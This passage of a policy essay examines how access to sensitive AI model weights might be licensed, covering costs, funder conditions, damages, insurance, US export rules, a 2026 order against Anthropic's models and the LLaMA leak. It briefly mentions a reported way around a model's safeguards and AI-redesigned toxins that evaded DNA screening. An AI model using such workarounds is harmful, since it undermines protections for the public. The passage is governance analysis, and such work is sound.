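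| Funder and developer of biology tools | Databases and foundation models | Writing its own license and training materials, for lack of any to copy |
| US national laboratory (epidemic modeling) | A detailed model of how an epidemic would spread in the US | Computing time, which limits how often it can run the model |

The national laboratories already employ lawyers, contract officers and staff who vet collaborators, so restricting access to one more model costs them little, whereas a small foundation has to buy each of these services.

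Under a weight license, the licensee pays for computing, while a developer that hosts its model keeps paying for as long as anyone uses it. At $2 an hour, running one cloud graphics processor all year costs $17,520, more than the roughly $10,000 it cost to train RoseTTAFold. For a small academic group, hosting may therefore be the most expensive option, a weight license cheaper, and open release nearly free. But for a level 4 model, a biosecurity expert would prefer hosting to a weight license, and a weight license to open release.

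Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers that follow suitable managed access procedures, which would remove much of the price advantage of giving out the weights. They also want funders to pay for shared platforms where needed. Their interviewees warned that the platforms would be expensive, since someone has to keep paying for computing, software maintenance and user support long after launch.

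### The Microsoft endowment

Microsoft found a more durable way to fund one small program. In late 2023, its researchers began studying whether AI protein-design tools could disguise dangerous proteins such as the poison ricin. The tools produced modified versions that got past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. Microsoft worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months to find and fix the weaknesses, and published the study in *Science* on October 2, 2025.

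Publishing everything would have shown attackers how to repeat the method. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some of the agencies and experts the company consulted wanted full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others wanted to withhold more. Microsoft chose a tiered access system, which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, runs on its behalf.

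IBBIS sorts the material by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Researchers requesting access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved researchers sign an agreement written for that material, which includes a promise not to disclose it. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has passed, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS had to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to support the program in perpetuity. It was modeled on Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, whose endowment is supposed to last as long as the university.

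The program covers data and code, not the weights of a frontier model. Its users receive files they can copy, so the problem of trusting them afterward is similar, but the files cost much less to look after than weights that need secure servers and regular audits.

A second study already uses the same system. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cut 5,505 of the redesigned sequences into about 700,000 fragments and tested whether four screening tools still recognized them. Two did so reliably for fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), and updated versions of the other two improved. The withheld data include the fragments and each tool's results, which would help anyone trying to avoid detection. Researchers can request the data through IBBIS. Adding a study to an existing program should cost far less than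 setting up a new one, though each addition means more work to pay for from a fund that was presumably sized for the first.

Microsoft didn't give the size of the endowment. A fund that spends 4 percent of its value each year needs $5 million to pay for $200,000 a year of reviewing, storage and legal work. To supervise weight licenses, inspecting 20 licensees twice a year at $25,000 per inspection would alone cost $1 million a year and need an endowment of $25 million.

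An endowment's best feature is that the reviewers' income doesn't depend on their decisions. They may have a slight motive to refuse, since every approval brings more work, but that is probably a safer bias than the one license fees create.

### License fees and the licensor's motives

A licensor that charges fees earns more by admitting more licensees. In the earlier example, 20 licensees each pay $500,000 a year. Suppose a 21st applies whose poor security gives it a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights each year. A leak would end $10 million of annual revenue, so admitting the applicant adds an expected loss of about $100,000 and a certain gain of $500,000, leaving the licensor about $400,000 better off. If a leak would also do $200 million of damage to other people, the expected damage is $2 million a year, but the licensor pays for none of it.

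The licensor could reduce this conflict by letting an outside committee decide on applications, as Microsoft did. It could also charge every applicant the same nonrefundable review fee, and charge successful applicants only the cost of supervision. It would then have no financial reason to prefer approving an application to refusing it.

Restricted research data offer a precedent for charging by the person. The Institute for Research on Innovation and Science (IRIS) at the University of Michigan keeps sensitive data in a protected computing environment. Applicants must name an administrator who will handle the payment of "seat fees", according to IRIS's *Data Access*. For model weights, such a fee would also encourage companies to limit access, which would reduce the risk from insiders because that risk grows with the number of people who can reach the file. At $2,000 a seat, access for 200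 employees would cost a company $400,000, compared with $20,000 for ten. Some employees would share a login to save money, so the licensor would have to check the access records.

Any fee also keeps out laboratories that can't pay. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project stressed that all legitimate users should have free or low-cost access. A funder could pay the fee for these laboratories, and would probably want something in return.

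### What funders can require of developers

Most biological models begin with a grant, so the funder can set conditions before the model exists. *The Republic of Science Grants*, a 2025 draft by Bloomfield, argues that legal scholars have treated grants mainly as a way to encourage invention and have overlooked that "science grants regulate science". A grant condition can also take effect much earlier than a law and apply to grantees in other countries.

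The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has gone furthest in applying this to AI. Under CEPI's *AI tool risk identification* (2026), applicants score their own tool on how much it would help an expert cause harm, how much it would lower the barrier for a non-expert, and how autonomously it works. They also compare its benefits with its risks, and must justify any plan to release it as fully open source. CEPI may then require an outside evaluation or managed access, pay for the safety work, or reject the project. The lead scientist signs the form and agrees to report changes.

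Paying for the safety work matters because an unfunded condition would burden small laboratories most. CEPI's approach is weaker in that developers score themselves and no score makes managed access compulsory. The form's only options for access are fully open code, an open interface or an interface for restricted users. A developer who wanted to license the weights to five vetted vaccine laboratories would have to explain that elsewhere.

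The requirement covers some users as well as developers. In a separate declaration for its grantees, CEPI (2026) requires the AI form from anyone using or developing AI tools to predict or modify viral sequences. CEPI says its biosecurity checks start when it sets research priorities and continue through the life of a project. Continued checks are important for AI tools because a model can become more hazardous when its developers add new laboratory data later in the project.

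CEPI has also committed to managed access on its own platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine for Disease X (a future epidemic whose cause is not yet known). The platform would bring together data and AI tools for work ranging from monitoring pathogens to seeking approval for a vaccine. Under the plan described in Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, users would face stricter verification for riskier capabilities, and those who need access to everything would sign legal agreements with CEPI and its partners. The same tiers would protect patients' data and companies' secrets, so CEPI can spread the cost of the checks over several purposes. Most users would presumably have hosted access and never hold any weights.

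Technical development of the platform has just begun, and its funding isn't secure. Devex, an international development news service, reported in February 2026 that CEPI needed $3.6 billion for its 2027–2031 strategy and had $1.1 billion. CEPI's support isn't an independent endorsement of NTI's framework, because Carter, who wrote the framework with Butchello, also advises CEPI, and Sentinel Bio, the philanthropy that paid for the framework, works with CEPI on the platform.

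Other funders could copy these conditions. CEPI was among the first to sign the Bio Funders Compact, which NTI hopes will strengthen "funding-based incentives" for good biosecurity practice. NTI reported that participants at a members' forum discussed requiring DNA screening in future grant agreements. The same agreements could specify who may receive a model's weights.

Public funders have concentrated on laboratories. In May 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to add a term to life-science grants covering dangerous gain-of-function research, experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. A recipient that violates the term can lose its funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, published a draft biosafety policy for comment.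 The draft would extend the agency's existing rules, which cover recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA, to all biohazards (NIH, 2026). No large public funder seems to have an equivalent of CEPI's form for AI models.

Funders can attach conditions to computing credits as easily as to cash. Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) put its backing at up to £300 million. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that only £100 million is public money. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits and model access. Such credits normally pay for hosted access, so the companies can support the lab generously without giving it any weights. The credits also cost the companies less than their face value if the processors would otherwise be idle.

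### When funders reward openness

Many funders push for openness instead. Harvard University's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, requires its grantees to make datasets public by the time they first publish, but its *Open Science Policies* make an exception for data that need controlled access. Without such an exception, a scientist with one grant that requires openness and another that requires restriction could be unable to comply with both.

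Researchers' careers are a harder problem than conflicting contracts. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, by a University of Virginia academic, predicts that promotion committees will give little credit for restricted releases, and notes that it took years to persuade them to value even open-source software. For this reason, and because hosting is a continuing cost, the paper argues that managed access is unlikely to catch on in the university laboratories that develop most of the latest models. This is a serious objection. A funder can require a researcher to restrict a model, but if the restriction would lose her a promotion, she has a strong incentive to describe the model as low-risk on the form.

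Journals could do more than funders to change this, because committees count publications. Most scientific journals require open data and tools, and the national laboratory with the epidemic model told Carter and Butchello that it had very few places to publish. *Science* accepted Microsoft's tiered system, which Microsoft believes was a first for a leading journal. A doctoral student could cite that decision as a precedent, though one paper from a large company doesn't show that she would get the same treatment.

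Grant conditions also have limits that journals can't fix. They don't bind a company that pays for its own research, and they lose force after the last payment. A researcher who doesn't want to fill in the form can also pay for a small model from a departmental budget.

### The applicant's own money

An applicant's finances can also help a licensor decide whom to trust. The grant papers that Carter and Butchello suggest for level 4 tools are good evidence because someone else has already examined the project. The award also usually lists the staff and gives an end date, which could also serve as the license's expiry date. The licensor should confirm the award directly with the funder, since a PDF is easy to forge.

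A company that finances its own research has no grant papers to show, so it would have to provide an approved budget or audited accounts instead. The source of the money matters as much as the amount, because a hostile government can fund its own front institution. A licensor should check large lenders as well as shareholders, since a lender may be able to take control of a company that misses a payment.

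The licensor also needs to know who could pay damages if the contract is broken. NIH makes the researcher's institution a party to its agreement for restricted human genomic data, with an authorized official signing on its behalf. A weight license should do the same, because a postdoctoral researcher could not pay substantial damages. If the licensee belongs to a corporate group, the licensor should check which company is signing, because a subsidiary may have a famous name but few assets.

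A licensee's solvency matters even if it never breaks the license terms. A failing company may lay off its security staff and sell servers that still hold the weights. US bankruptcy law generally overrides contract terms that end an agreement because one side has gone bankrupt. Courts make an exception for many patent and copyright licenses, but the exception may not cover model weights, whose copyright status is doubtful. A licensor would do better to require notice when, for instance, the licensee has less than six months of cash left, and to recover the weights while the company still has staff to delete them.

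### Why damages may not deter

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a rational offender compares the gain from an offense with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a licensee could make $5 million by secretly selling a copy of the weights, and the licensor detects such breaches one time in ten. The penalty has to exceed $50 million to deter the sale, because a tenth of $50 million is $5 million.

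A firm with $20 million can't pay that. Even if it loses everything when caught, its expected loss is $2 million, well below the $5 million gain. A $100 million penalty in the contract wouldn't change this, because the firm can lose only what it has. Steven Shavell analyzed such firms in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Courts would probably not award $50 million, since ten times the gain looks like a punishment. Federal trade-secret law allows extra damages of up to twice the ordinary amount for willful theft. If the ordinary damages were $5 million, the total could reach $15 million. With a 10% chance of having to pay, the expected penalty would be only $1.5 million.

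The licensor has better ways to deter this firm than a larger penalty:

- **Detection.** If the licensor caught more than one breach in four, the threat of losing $20 million would be enough.
- **Future access.** If the firm also expected $35 million in profit from this model and its successors, a breach would put $55 million at risk. The expected loss would be $5.5 million, slightly more than the gain.
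- **A guarantor.** A parent company with $500 million could promise to pay what the firm can't.

Losing grants could be the strongest threat to a university. If funders punished the misuse of weights with a penalty like the one for gain-of-function research, a university with $100 million a year in federal life-science grants could lose $500 million over five years. At the same detection rate, the expected loss would be $50 million.

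These numbers assume that the firm weighs gains and losses by their expected value. Many managers give the risk of ruin more weight than this, so a smaller penalty might stop them. But an employee might sell the weights, keep the $5 million and leave the firm to pay the damages. A foreign government might also offer much more than $5 million.

### Insurance and the nuclear comparison

Limited assets also lead firms to spend too little on security. Suppose a leak would do $50 million of damage, and better security costing $600,000 a year would cut the annual chance of a leak from 3 percent to 1 percent. The security is worth buying because it prevents $1 million of expected damage each year. But a firm that can lose only $20 million reduces its own expected losses by just $400,000 a year, so it doesn't buy the security.

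Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the licensor required $50 million of cover and the insurer priced it accurately, better security would lower the firm's premium by about $1 million a year, so the firm would invest in it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the server room. This works only if insurers can tell good security from bad, and they have very little experience with leaked weights on which to base a price. NTI has proposed bringing insurers and biologists together to agree on standards for biological risk, which would be a necessary step. Insurance won't do much about deliberate misuse, since policies usually exclude it.

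The United States places strict financial requirements on nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required most applicants for a reactor license, other than regulated utilities, to show that they can pay to build and run the plant. Owners must also set aside money to dismantle it, which is comparable to paying in advance for the verified deletion of weights. US law restricts foreign ownership of reactors too, although Congress relaxed the rule for many allied countries in 2024.

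Since January 2024, each large US reactor site has had to carry $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor toward the rest, or roughly $15 billion in total. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect members' plants.

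Licensees of a sensitive model could form a smaller pool. If 20 of them each promised to pay up to $2.5 million after a leak by any member, up to $50 million would be available, and a firm with $20 million could afford its share. The pool would do much more to compensate victims than to deter cheating, because a licensee that cheated would lose only $2.5 million more than before. Victims would also have to show that the leaked model contributed to their injury, which might occur years after the leak and in another country. That is usually harder than tracing radiation to a damaged reactor.

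Universities would struggle to buy $50 million of insurance for one research model. Congress faced the same problem with university research reactors and exempted nonprofit educational institutions from the insurance requirement. The federal government covers their liability above $250,000, up to $500 million. A private licensor can't offer comparable protection. A large research funder might be able to, but the vaccine collaboration in Carter and Butchello's case studies was already worried about its own liability.

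## When a government decides who may have a model

A developer that grants a weight license chooses who receives the weights. A government can take over part of that choice by requiring the developer to get official permission before sharing a model. This permission is also called a license, but the government grants it to the developer, and the organization that wants the model may not be involved.

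Suppose a US developer wants to send the weights of a sensitive model to a vaccine laboratory in Brazil, and US law requires an export license. The laboratory would still need the developer's permission, because the export license wouldn't oblige the developer to share anything. The developer couldn't waive the government's conditions. A laboratory that broke its contract would owe damages, while a company that broke US export law could face civil or criminal penalties. Export law also covers later transfers, so the laboratory might need US permission to send the weights on to Argentina even if its contract allowed it.

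Governments have some advantages in choosing recipients. An intelligence agency may know that a respectable-looking institute belongs to a foreign army, which a developer is unlikely to learn from the institute's website. But a government also has political interests that a developer's vetting staff don't, and it can impose its choices on every developer at once.

### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

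The most detailed attempt to license weights in this way was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also required a license to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless those weights were public. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

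BIS chose this threshold because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models. It expected the next generation, above the threshold, to make developing weapons and carrying out cyberattacks significantly easier. It also argued that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model.

BIS exempted open models of any size. It knew of none trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because there is little reason to steal a model's weights when a better model can be downloaded.

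The threshold could therefore rise over time. If the best open model performed as well as a typical closed model trained with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer need a license. A fine-tuned open model would also stay outside the rule if the extra training used less than a quarter of the new threshold, or 10<sup>26</sup> operations in this example. A Chinese company could have loosened US controls on American models by publishing a strong model of its own. This is odd but sensible, because a restriction achieves little once a good substitute is freely available.

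The table shows how the rule would have treated some transfers by a US developer.

| What the developer wants to share | What it would have needed |
|---|---|
| Published weights, with anyone | No license |
| A closed model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | No license |
| A closed model above the threshold but weaker than the best open model | No license |
| A leading closed model, with a Norwegian company's secure data center in Kenya | No license, under an exception for firms from allied countries |
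| The same model, with the French branch of an Indian company | A license, which BIS would normally grant |
| The same model, with a university in Brazil | A license, which BIS would normally refuse |
| Hosted access to the same model, for a customer in Brazil | No new permission |

The exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 favored places, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of western Europe. They could keep the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* required the facility storing them to comply with three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines for data centers, whether or not BIS had approved the facility for anything else.

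The exporter was responsible for making sure that the recipient had these protections in place. In practice, the exporter would have needed a contract requiring them, and probably a right to inspect. Much of the rule's enforcement would thus have depended on private weight licenses.

BIS judged recipients mainly by nationality and security, and its exception did not require them to describe a project. The Norwegian company could have received the weights without explaining what it wanted them for, while a Brazilian university with an excellent project and a well-guarded server would have faced a presumption of refusal. NTI's checks emphasize nearly the opposite. The compute threshold would also have missed small biological models.

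The rule mostly didn't cover deliveries inside the United States, because they aren't exports. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), but BIS exempted people who worked for companies from the United States or the favored places. Under these terms, OpenAI wouldn't have needed a license to deliver o3 to Los Alamos.

### How the rule ended

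Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it considered "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and that it planned to rescind it. Rescinding a regulation requires a formal procedure, which the department took another 18 months to complete.

In the meantime, the rule's status was confusing. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes it as "defunct", but its text was still in the federal code on August 7, 2026. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect but the department was operating as though it were already gone.

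BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal removed the export classification for model weights. Developers can now ignore the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and the exception for allied firms. The rule is still a useful worked example of how a government might license weights, but it provides no evidence of how well licensing works, because BIS never enforced it.

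### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted AI models again, this time through letters to one company. The June and July restrictions concerned customers' access to models hosted by the developers or their cloud partners. None of the announcements described anyone receiving weights.

Anthropic had warned in April that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that a developer could give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before sharing it with trusted partners, so the public might wait much longer. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. The legal site Just Security pointed out that the president couldn't have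 required licenses without authority from Congress.

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to block every foreign national from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with stronger safeguards. The order covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

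Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific reason. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It had an interest in saying so, but Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of the research behind the complaint.

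Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Commerce relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations let BIS tell a particular company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

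Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the power as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented. A risk involving Chinese and Russian intelligence is a plausible reason to restrict a hacking tool, but a much weaker reason to cut off users such as a Canadian accountant.

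The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export. BIS had taken roughly the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress would have given BIS new power over remote access, which Mayer Brown reasonably sees as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

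### Approved partners and the return of the models

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic described the partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers began the same day. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that the company hadn't named any of them. OpenAI had received no export order. It said it was acting at the government's request, and that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. But its main rival had just lost two products overnight, so OpenAI's agreement was voluntary only in a narrow sense.

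Anthropic's models returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, 12 days after its limited launch.

The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. The BIS rule of November 19 adds controls on remote access, but these cover chips in data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and others under similar restrictions. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows but doesn't entirely overturn BIS's old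 position on cloud services. A developer therefore still can't be sure whether letting a foreigner use its hosted model counts as an export.

### What the episode suggests about weights

Anthropic could obey the order within hours because it controlled the servers. If it had already licensed the weights to 20 foreign laboratories, the order could have stopped new deliveries, but existing copies would have kept running unless they were in enclaves that needed a new key every month. Sending a key abroad would probably have required a government license too, so laboratories using those enclaves would have lost the model within a month through no fault of their own.

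Before building a research program around an American model, a foreign licensee should consider that a government could suspend its license. The contract could say whether the licensee would then get its money back and whether it could finish work already under way. The licensor can promise to apply for permission promptly, although it can't guarantee that the government won't intervene.

Nationality was also a clumsy way to choose users. Hospitals, banks and software companies employ people from many countries, and few can keep some of their staff off a shared system. The partners could not sensibly use the model until Lutnick's second letter exempted their foreign employees. BIS had anticipated this problem in 2025 with its exemption for employees. For weights, a short list of named, vetted people would be easier to enforce than a ban on foreigners, and probably safer.

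The government released the more powerful Mythos 5 before the public version, which critics found strange. In principle the order makes sense, because giving a dangerous model to a known power grid operator may be safer than giving a milder one to an anonymous member of the public. The same reasoning supports weight licenses. It would be more convincing if officials had explained how they chose the partners. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

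Even a well-run government process would give a licensor only some of the information it needs. The June approvals don't show whether any of the partners could protect a copy of the weights, so a developer would still have to check that itself.

### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a government licensing requirement for weights may also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules against publishing something without official permission. A private developer can refuse to license its weights without raising this problem, because the First Amendment doesn't bind private companies.

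The argument dates to a 1990s dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused permission under its export rules. A federal appeals court sided with him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again. Other courts adopted the reasoning anyway, and many programmers came to believe that all code is speech.

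Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from Bernstein's source code. An engineer can learn how the program works by reading the code, but nobody can learn anything by reading billions of numbers. People share weights mainly so that a computer can run them. Someone could study the weights to learn about the model, but that isn't enough to make them speech, because a padlock can also be studied to learn about padlocks. Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield have added that no human writes the weights, which is also the main argument against copyright in them.

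On the other side, *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that model weights are protected expression because developers select an enormous collection of human writing and decide how much each part should count. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis sees no principled reason why the protection should end once a developer encodes the compilation as weights, since a digital photograph is also unreadable until software decodes it. Paradis adds that weights carry something like a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

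If Paradis is right, a law aimed at the weights of language models would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The government would need a compelling reason and a rule that restricted no more speech than necessary. Preventing cyberattacks on hospitals would surely be a compelling reason. A rule based on tests of what each model can do would be easier to defend as precise than one based on a compute threshold.

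Paradis's case is strongest on the developers' editorial choices, which critics who describe training as automatic tend to overlook. But people usually seek a model's weights to use the model, not to find out what its developers think, and a government worried about a model that breaks into computers is concerned with what the model does. So Rozenshtein's view seems more persuasive for the models that call for a weight license. It is even more persuasive when a developer sends a confidential file to one laboratory, which is very different from publishing ideas.

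Biological models are largely outside the dispute, because Paradis limits his argument to language models. He assumes a protein-folding model would get whatever protection scientific data get. So even a court that accepted his whole argument might let the government license access to the weights of a model that designs viruses.

Rozenshtein's argument may also support the June order less than it supports a rule on weights. He accepts that people might have a First Amendment right to use a model, but observes that most can do so through a hosted service and don't need the file. The 2025 rule didn't restrict hosted services, but the June order took away the hosted service, and in practice Americans lost it too.

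The courts haven't settled whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposed in October that lawmakers build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Older Supreme Court cases suggest what those protections might include. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves to justify a ban, and get a prompt ruling. In a 1988 case, it rejected a system in Lakewood, Ohio, that let the mayor refuse permits for newspaper boxes without clear standards.

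The June order would have done badly by these standards. Anthropic got no specific explanation, and the court challenge came from a customer. Challengers are also at a disadvantage because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the main law people use to challenge federal agencies.

The film cases don't fit weights perfectly, though. If a censor misses a deadline and a cinema shows an obscene film, the harm is limited and a court can still stop the next showing, but nobody can get weights back if they go to a front company because a licensing office missed its deadline. Lawmakers could set short deadlines for the decision and for a judge's review, and require the weights to stay where they are until the judge has ruled. The government would also have to show the judge its evidence, in a closed hearing if necessary. A developer with a good case might lose a few weeks,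 which seems acceptable.

### Favoritism and the concentration of power

Clear standards and quick appeals would also help with the political objection to government licensing, which is that a president who decides who gets a powerful model can reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives the example of an administration that secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. The administration could also hold back one company's model while a competitor with ties to the president's family released its own, or demand changes to a model's political answers in return for approval.

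The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of President Trump, but it has some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company objected to some military uses of AI, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models. Trump had also suggested that the government might own stakes in leading AI companies, which would give it a financial interest in which models reached the market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the GPT-5.6 release with Lutnick two days beforehand, an opportunity that a small developer or a university could hardly expect.

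None of this proves that politics determined the outcome. Anthropic had itself warned about Mythos, so officials had a reason to look at its models first. They then asked OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, to limit its release, and they let Anthropic restore its models within three weeks. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But without published criteria or a list of approved customers, outsiders can't tell a fair decision from a corrupt one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the system had no law, process or oversight.

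Favoritism would do more lasting damage with weights than with hosted access. With hosted access, other customers caught up with OpenAI's first 20 within two weeks. A company that received the weights of a restricted model could adapt the model to its own business and keep its advantage for years. It could also have a strong interest in persuading officials not to approve its competitors. A security agency with the weights could use the model against the government's domestic opponents, and the developer could not see or stop this.

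Leaving the choice to developers would also concentrate power. A company can choose its trusted partners as secretly as a government can, prefer its investors and largest customers, and exclude anyone who might compete with it. Voters can't remove its executives, and a rejected applicant usually has no right to an explanation. Anthropic, itself a developer, wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

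Splitting the decision between the government and the developer would leave less room for abuse by either. The government could publish general criteria and veto applicants on specific security grounds. The developer, or an independent committee like the one that reviews requests for Microsoft's data, could then choose among the rest. The 2025 rule was closer to this than the June letters, because it treated all companies from the same country alike. But it still let officials decide which countries to favor, and Brazil, which was not on the list, might reasonably have asked why.

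The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. A public list of everyone who holds a model's weights would help thieves find targets, so officials could instead give the list in confidence to a congressional committee or an inspector general, along with the names of rejected applicants and the reasons for each rejection. An inspector could then check whether similar applicants were treated alike, which would be impossible with only the approved names.

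## How often restricted weights have leaked

A confidential list of everyone who holds a model's weights would also help show how often licensed weights leak. For now, outsiders have two well-documented cases to study, from 2023 and 2024. Both involved language models, and neither developer seems to have imposed the kind of security rules a sensitive model would need.

### Meta's first LLaMA model

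Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta granted access case by case for noncommercial use. Meta said these terms were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

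On Friday, March 3, someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing large files that has no central server to shut down because downloaders pass pieces to one another. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes how quickly the link spread.

According to a page on GitHub (2023), the torrent included the unique download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, apparently through carelessness. Meta could have used that link to find out whose approval had led to the leak. Strangers could also use it to download the files without the torrent, and a programmer published a script that did so about 3.6 times as fast, which would have cut the download time from around six hours to less than two. If Meta's links had stopped working after one download, the script would have been useless, but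 the torrent would still have worked.

Meta didn't deny the leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of releasing models. It also sent takedown requests but later gave up on them. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

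In a June 2023 letter (US Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. The number approved would make the case much more informative, but it doesn't seem to be public. Meta later reported more than 100,000 requests for access, without saying how many it had granted or how many came before the leak. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

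The LLaMA leak is good evidence that a developer can't expect a popular model's weights to stay private after sharing them with a large, loosely supervised group of researchers. It is much weaker evidence that weights would leak if they were licensed to five companies with guarded servers.

### Mistral's early-access model

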